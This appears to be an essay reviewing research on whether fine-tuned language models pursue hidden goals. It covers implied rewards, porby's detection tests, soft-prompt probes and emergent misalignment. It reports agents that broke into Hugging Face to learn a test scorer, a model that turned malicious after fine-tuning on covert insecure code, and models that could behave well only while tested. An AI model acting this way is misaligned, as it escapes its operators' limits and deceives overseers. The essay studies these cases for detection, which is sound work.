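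We would also expect a competent agent to be well calibrated. A thief, for example, benefits from an accurate estimate of the chance of being caught. RLCR rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, but does not require the probabilities with which it chooses its words to be accurate. A model could therefore report its beliefs accurately and still choose its words to serve some other goal.

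Poor calibration is equally weak evidence that a model has goals. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident but had no goals. Adjusting a single temperature largely fixed the calibration of the model Kadavath and colleagues tested, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened its probabilities. Sharpening makes already likely outputs more likely, whatever their consequences. If 90% of fine-tuned models without goals and 95% of those with goals were miscalibrated, finding that a model is miscalibrated would raise the odds that it has goals by only about 6%.

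### Every fine-tuned model has an implied reward

It is tempting to look at how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model and read off what it wants. The mathematics of DPO shows why this is too easy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised training and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

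This identity, which DPO relies on, also applies to models that were not trained on a reward. For any fine-tuned model $\pi$ that gives zero probability to every answer with zero probability under its base model, we can define an implied reward as the first term alone. Then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}=\pi$, so the fine-tuned model is the base model tilted by this reward, and is exactly the optimum for it.

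Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the base model gives A 60% while the fine-tuned model gives it 90%. With $\beta=0.1$, the implied reward is 0.04 for A and −0.14 for B. These figures would be the same whether the change came from raters preferring A or from a software fault that scrambled some of the parameters. Their size means little, because $\beta=1$ would make them ten times as large.

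A deviation from the base model therefore doesn't prove that the model has a goal. It is stronger evidence if a short description of the implied reward, such as "sends customers to a certain company", predicts the deviation in many new and unrelated contexts. Even then, the goal might belong to a character in the text. A polite assistant has a consistent implied reward for politeness, but that reward would disappear if a user asked for a scene with a rude waiter. A goal that persisted whichever character the model was writing would be evidence that the model itself has the goal.

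### porby's two tests

porby proposed two kinds of test in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. The first compares human-written endings with the model's own:

1. Collect texts by people and cut each one in half.
2. Have the model write a new second half, one token at a time.
3. Score the original and the new version with a reward function, which might measure how much money the main character ends up with.
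4. Add up the scores for all the texts, and repeat with many other reward functions.

If the scores of the model's versions and the originals differ much more on one reward function than on the others, researchers should look more closely, though porby gives no fixed threshold. They could then have the model continue the text many times from one suspicious position to see whether its choice there favours the outcome in question.

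Nobody can try every possible reward function, but porby considers some goals much more likely than others. One obvious candidate is making later tokens easier to predict, which would lead a model to write endings more predictable than the human ones. Testing a thousand reward functions would produce about 50 significant differences by chance at the usual 5% level, so any finding would need confirmation on new texts. The test is also hard to apply to a chat model, whose endings differ from human ones in many ways that its developers intended. Finally, a model able to detect the test could behave well during it.

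The second test directly compares the model's next-token probabilities with a reference distribution. It also requires a network that estimates how much reward is likely to follow each possible next token. If the model tends to deviate from the reference towards tokens with a high expected reward, it may be biased towards that goal. For a fine-tuned model, the base model can serve as the reference, provided that the base model has no goals of its own.

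To apply this idea, one would have to separate such a bias from ordinary sharpening. A simple way, which is not porby's, is to fit

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=k\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\lambda\,\big[Q(a)-Q(b)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward after a token, $k$ measures sharpening and $\lambda$ measures bias towards the goal. Suppose a question comes in two versions, and the base model gives A 60% in both. In the first version, answer A would lead the user to spend more money, and in the second, answer B would. A fine-tuned model that gives A 73% both times has only become sharper. One that gives A 85% in the first version and 58% in the second has become about equally sharp, but it also leans towards whichever answer makes the user spend.

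porby called his tests "sledgehammers" and hoped for cheaper ones. One idea was to prompt predictors to pursue known goals, then train a detector on their output distributions. It might recognise only goals like those in its training data, but porby pointed out that safety doesn't require knowing which goal a model has. It would be enough to detect that some goal is biasing its predictions.

He had not run the tests when he submitted the proposal, and he later added that he expected to publish a post called "An unsurprising failure to elicit model-level instrumental behavior". He thought the tests were worth running anyway, because evidence of such a goal in an existing predictive model would be very bad news. No one appears to have published results from either test in the form he described.

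### Searching for withheld predictions

porby did publish a related experiment under his real name, Ross Nordby. In a forum post that introduced it, *Soft prompts for evaluation*, he wrote that it partly took over from his earlier attempts to check goal agnosticism. The idea is that if a model makes worse predictions than it could because it is pursuing something else, the right input might bring out the better ones.

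In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) used soft prompts to search for such inputs. A model converts each token of an ordinary prompt into a long list of numbers. A soft prompt supplies such numbers directly. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This search is far more powerful than trying different wordings, and an ability would be hard to hide from the same kind of optimisation that produced it.

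Nordby first trained soft prompts to improve next-token prediction in three Pythia base models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters. He found no sign that the models had predictive ability they weren't using. The prompts did not improve prediction on the kind of text the models were trained on. For the largest model, the loss was 2.64 nats without a prompt and 2.66 nats with a 64-token prompt. On a different collection of web text, 64-token prompts lowered the loss by at most 0.02 nats, perhaps because they adapted the models slightly to the new text.

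This is the result porby expected, and it is weak evidence about more capable models, because the models tested were tiny and there was too little computing power to train most of the prompts fully. The result on familiar text is also a poor test, because pretraining would already have corrected most biases there.

A second experiment used the base and chat versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Nordby trained soft prompts to make each version predict ordinary web text. The table gives the average loss in nats per token.

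| Length of soft prompt | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 4 tokens | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 tokens | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 tokens | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

Chat training had made the model slightly worse at predicting web text. The longest prompt closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the original and chat-trained versions, so the right input could still recover much of the lost accuracy. Both versions improved partly because the prompts adapted them to a new collection of text, but comparing the two controls for that.

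Nordby concludes that fine-tuning is often shallow enough for an input to undo it. His evidence comes from a small model with light chat training, and the prompted model still tended to write dialogues. The loss figures measure the size of the deviation but don't show whether it favoured any outcome.

### How much reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged. They compared published models from before and after training, and counted a parameter as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001.

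| Training | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|
| SFT | 6–15% |
| DPO, two Tülu 3 models | 81% and 95% |
| GRPO, DeepSeek Math 7B | 69% |
| GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most interesting case because its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, for more than 8,000 steps. Although only 14% of its 671 billion parameters changed, that is still about 94 billion. The changes also reached nearly every part of the network. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank of the updates, it was almost as high as possible, meaning that the updates were not confined to a few directions, unlike LoRA's.

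The changed parameters accounted for nearly all of the training's effect. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training of one model that used DPO and one that used PRIME, another reinforcement-learning method, adjusting only the parameters that had changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on every test, and their parameters were almost identical to the originals'.

Some of the stability comes from rounding. The models store each parameter in a 16-bit format where a value near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller changes disappear. But the same rounding applies to SFT, so it can't explain why SFT changes so much more.

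A KL penalty made little difference to how many parameters changed. Mukherjee and colleagues think few changed mainly because the model learns from text close to what it already writes. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, so it can reinforce only what the model produces at least occasionally. Pretraining therefore still influences the model by determining which answers it tries.

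The same pattern appears in the outputs. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. Each trained version solved mathematics problems from AIME 2024, and the team compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in its answers. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

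The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with a training method called DAPO, and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, which restricts changes more tightly. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the similarity can't depend on one. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

These percentages partly reflect how predictable mathematical writing is. At most of the positions where the models agreed, both gave one token nearly all the probability, as they would halfway through copying an equation. The measure is also insensitive to changes in the probability of rare tokens. If the probability of a harmful continuation rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence would be only about 0.0003.

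The few positions that did change had a large effect on accuracy. When the Qwen team inserted a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers as it wrote them, the base model's accuracy gradually rose towards the trained model's. Inserting a similarly small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. On average, the two models diverged most at the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach. DAPO also overrode some choices the base model had been confident about.

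This weakens any argument that a fine-tuned model is safe because it resembles its base model. The two can agree at nearly every token and still reach different conclusions, because a few tokens determine how the rest of the text develops. If reinforcement learning gave a model a goal, that goal could affect the output through the same few positions. These positions are where porby's second test should be applied, but *Sparse but Critical* examines their effect on accuracy and does not test for a bias towards any other outcome.

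How much fine-tuning changes a model is also a poor guide to its calibration. SFT changes far more parameters than DPO, yet the SFT model was better calibrated in the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues. Because SFT keeps the predictive loss, it can change a model a lot and still leave it a predictor of the new text. DPO can move a model away from prediction with much smaller changes.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

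If reinforcement learning only selects among things the base model could already do, predictive training still sets the limits of the model's abilities. *Sparse but Critical* supports this view for single tokens. Even where the base and fine-tuned models' distributions differed most, RLVR mainly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about whole answers in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt. When both had hundreds of attempts at each problem, the base models caught up and often solved more. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once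 in 256. Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes it far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem with repeated attempts.

Longer training may have a larger effect. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some that its base model failed no matter how many attempts the base model was given. They kept a KL penalty but regularly replaced the reference model with a more recent copy of the trained one, so the penalty no longer tied the model to its original predictions.

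These findings can be reconciled. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model succeeds 37% of the time. At each step it still picks the option that was most likely under the base model, but it now regularly produces solutions that a few hundred samples from the base model would almost never include. The same arithmetic applies to a long, harmful plan. Even if every step is likely under the base model, that is little reassurance when the base model would almost never have produced the whole plan.

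### The assistant as a character

In janus's account of language models as simulators, a chat assistant is one of the characters a base model can write, and fine-tuning makes it the default. The assistant's goals would then belong to the character in the generated text, and the underlying model could still be a predictor.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that predictive training still governs fine-tuned models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On some unrelated questions, the resulting model praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A predictor would behave in much this way, because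 secretly sabotaged code is evidence of a malicious author who would say other malicious things, while code written for a class is evidence of a helpful author.

The experiment used SFT, so predictive loss alone was enough to bring out a harmful character. The result supports the claim that fine-tuned models still work like predictors, but it also shows that working like a predictor does little to guarantee safety.

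Nordby's chat experiment also fits this account. With a short soft prompt, TinyLlama still wrote conversations, but the assistant in them had a different personality and was much more willing to go along with questionable requests.

The account is less certain for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. A base model writes as an assistant only when its input calls for one. porby suspects that fine-tuning can remove this condition, making the values of one character among many a permanent part of the model. He expected the resulting changes in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to look more like noise than like a hidden aim, at least for the chat models of 2023. He made no such prediction for heavy training on a distant reward.

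### The share of computing power

Developers publish few figures on how much computing power each stage of training uses, but those from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning's share was growing. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for R1-Zero's base model and about 100,000 for the reinforcement learning, less than 4% as much. In December 2025, it reported that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart on which reinforcement learning used about as much computing power as pretraining.

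A training stage's share of compute doesn't measure its influence on the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), much of the compute goes into generating answers, and a right-or-wrong grade provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, so predictive loss would probably remain the main source of what a model knows even if both stages used the same amount of compute.

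But although the verdicts provide few bits of information, all of them concern whether the model succeeds. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost less than 4% as much as pretraining, and it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 16% to over 70%. Pretraining can therefore supply nearly all of a model's knowledge while a much smaller amount of reinforcement learning determines what the model uses that knowledge for.

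### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. The evaluation organisation METR reported this in August. The break-in was the best known of several such incidents that year.

Such incidents show that systems trained by reinforcement learning can pursue an objective through many steps and beyond the limits their operators set. They are strong evidence that initial predictive training won't by itself keep a deployed agent within those limits. But they don't show whether the objective belonged to the model or to the role that its instructions and training had set up. An agent whose task is to score well on a test may attack the scorer without having any aim that it would keep if its task changed.

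Researchers at Anthropic who study misconduct by AI agents draw a related distinction between ordinary mistakes and cases where the model understood that it was in conflict with its operator and went ahead anyway. To tell which occurred, they examine what the model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed when they altered the situation slightly. They also read its written reasoning, but cautiously, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

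Changing the agent's situation could also help answer porby's question. If the agent stops seeking access to a scorer once its instructions no longer mention a test, the objective probably came from its input. Prediction becomes a much less plausible explanation if the agent still seeks that access while writing a poem or translating a letter.
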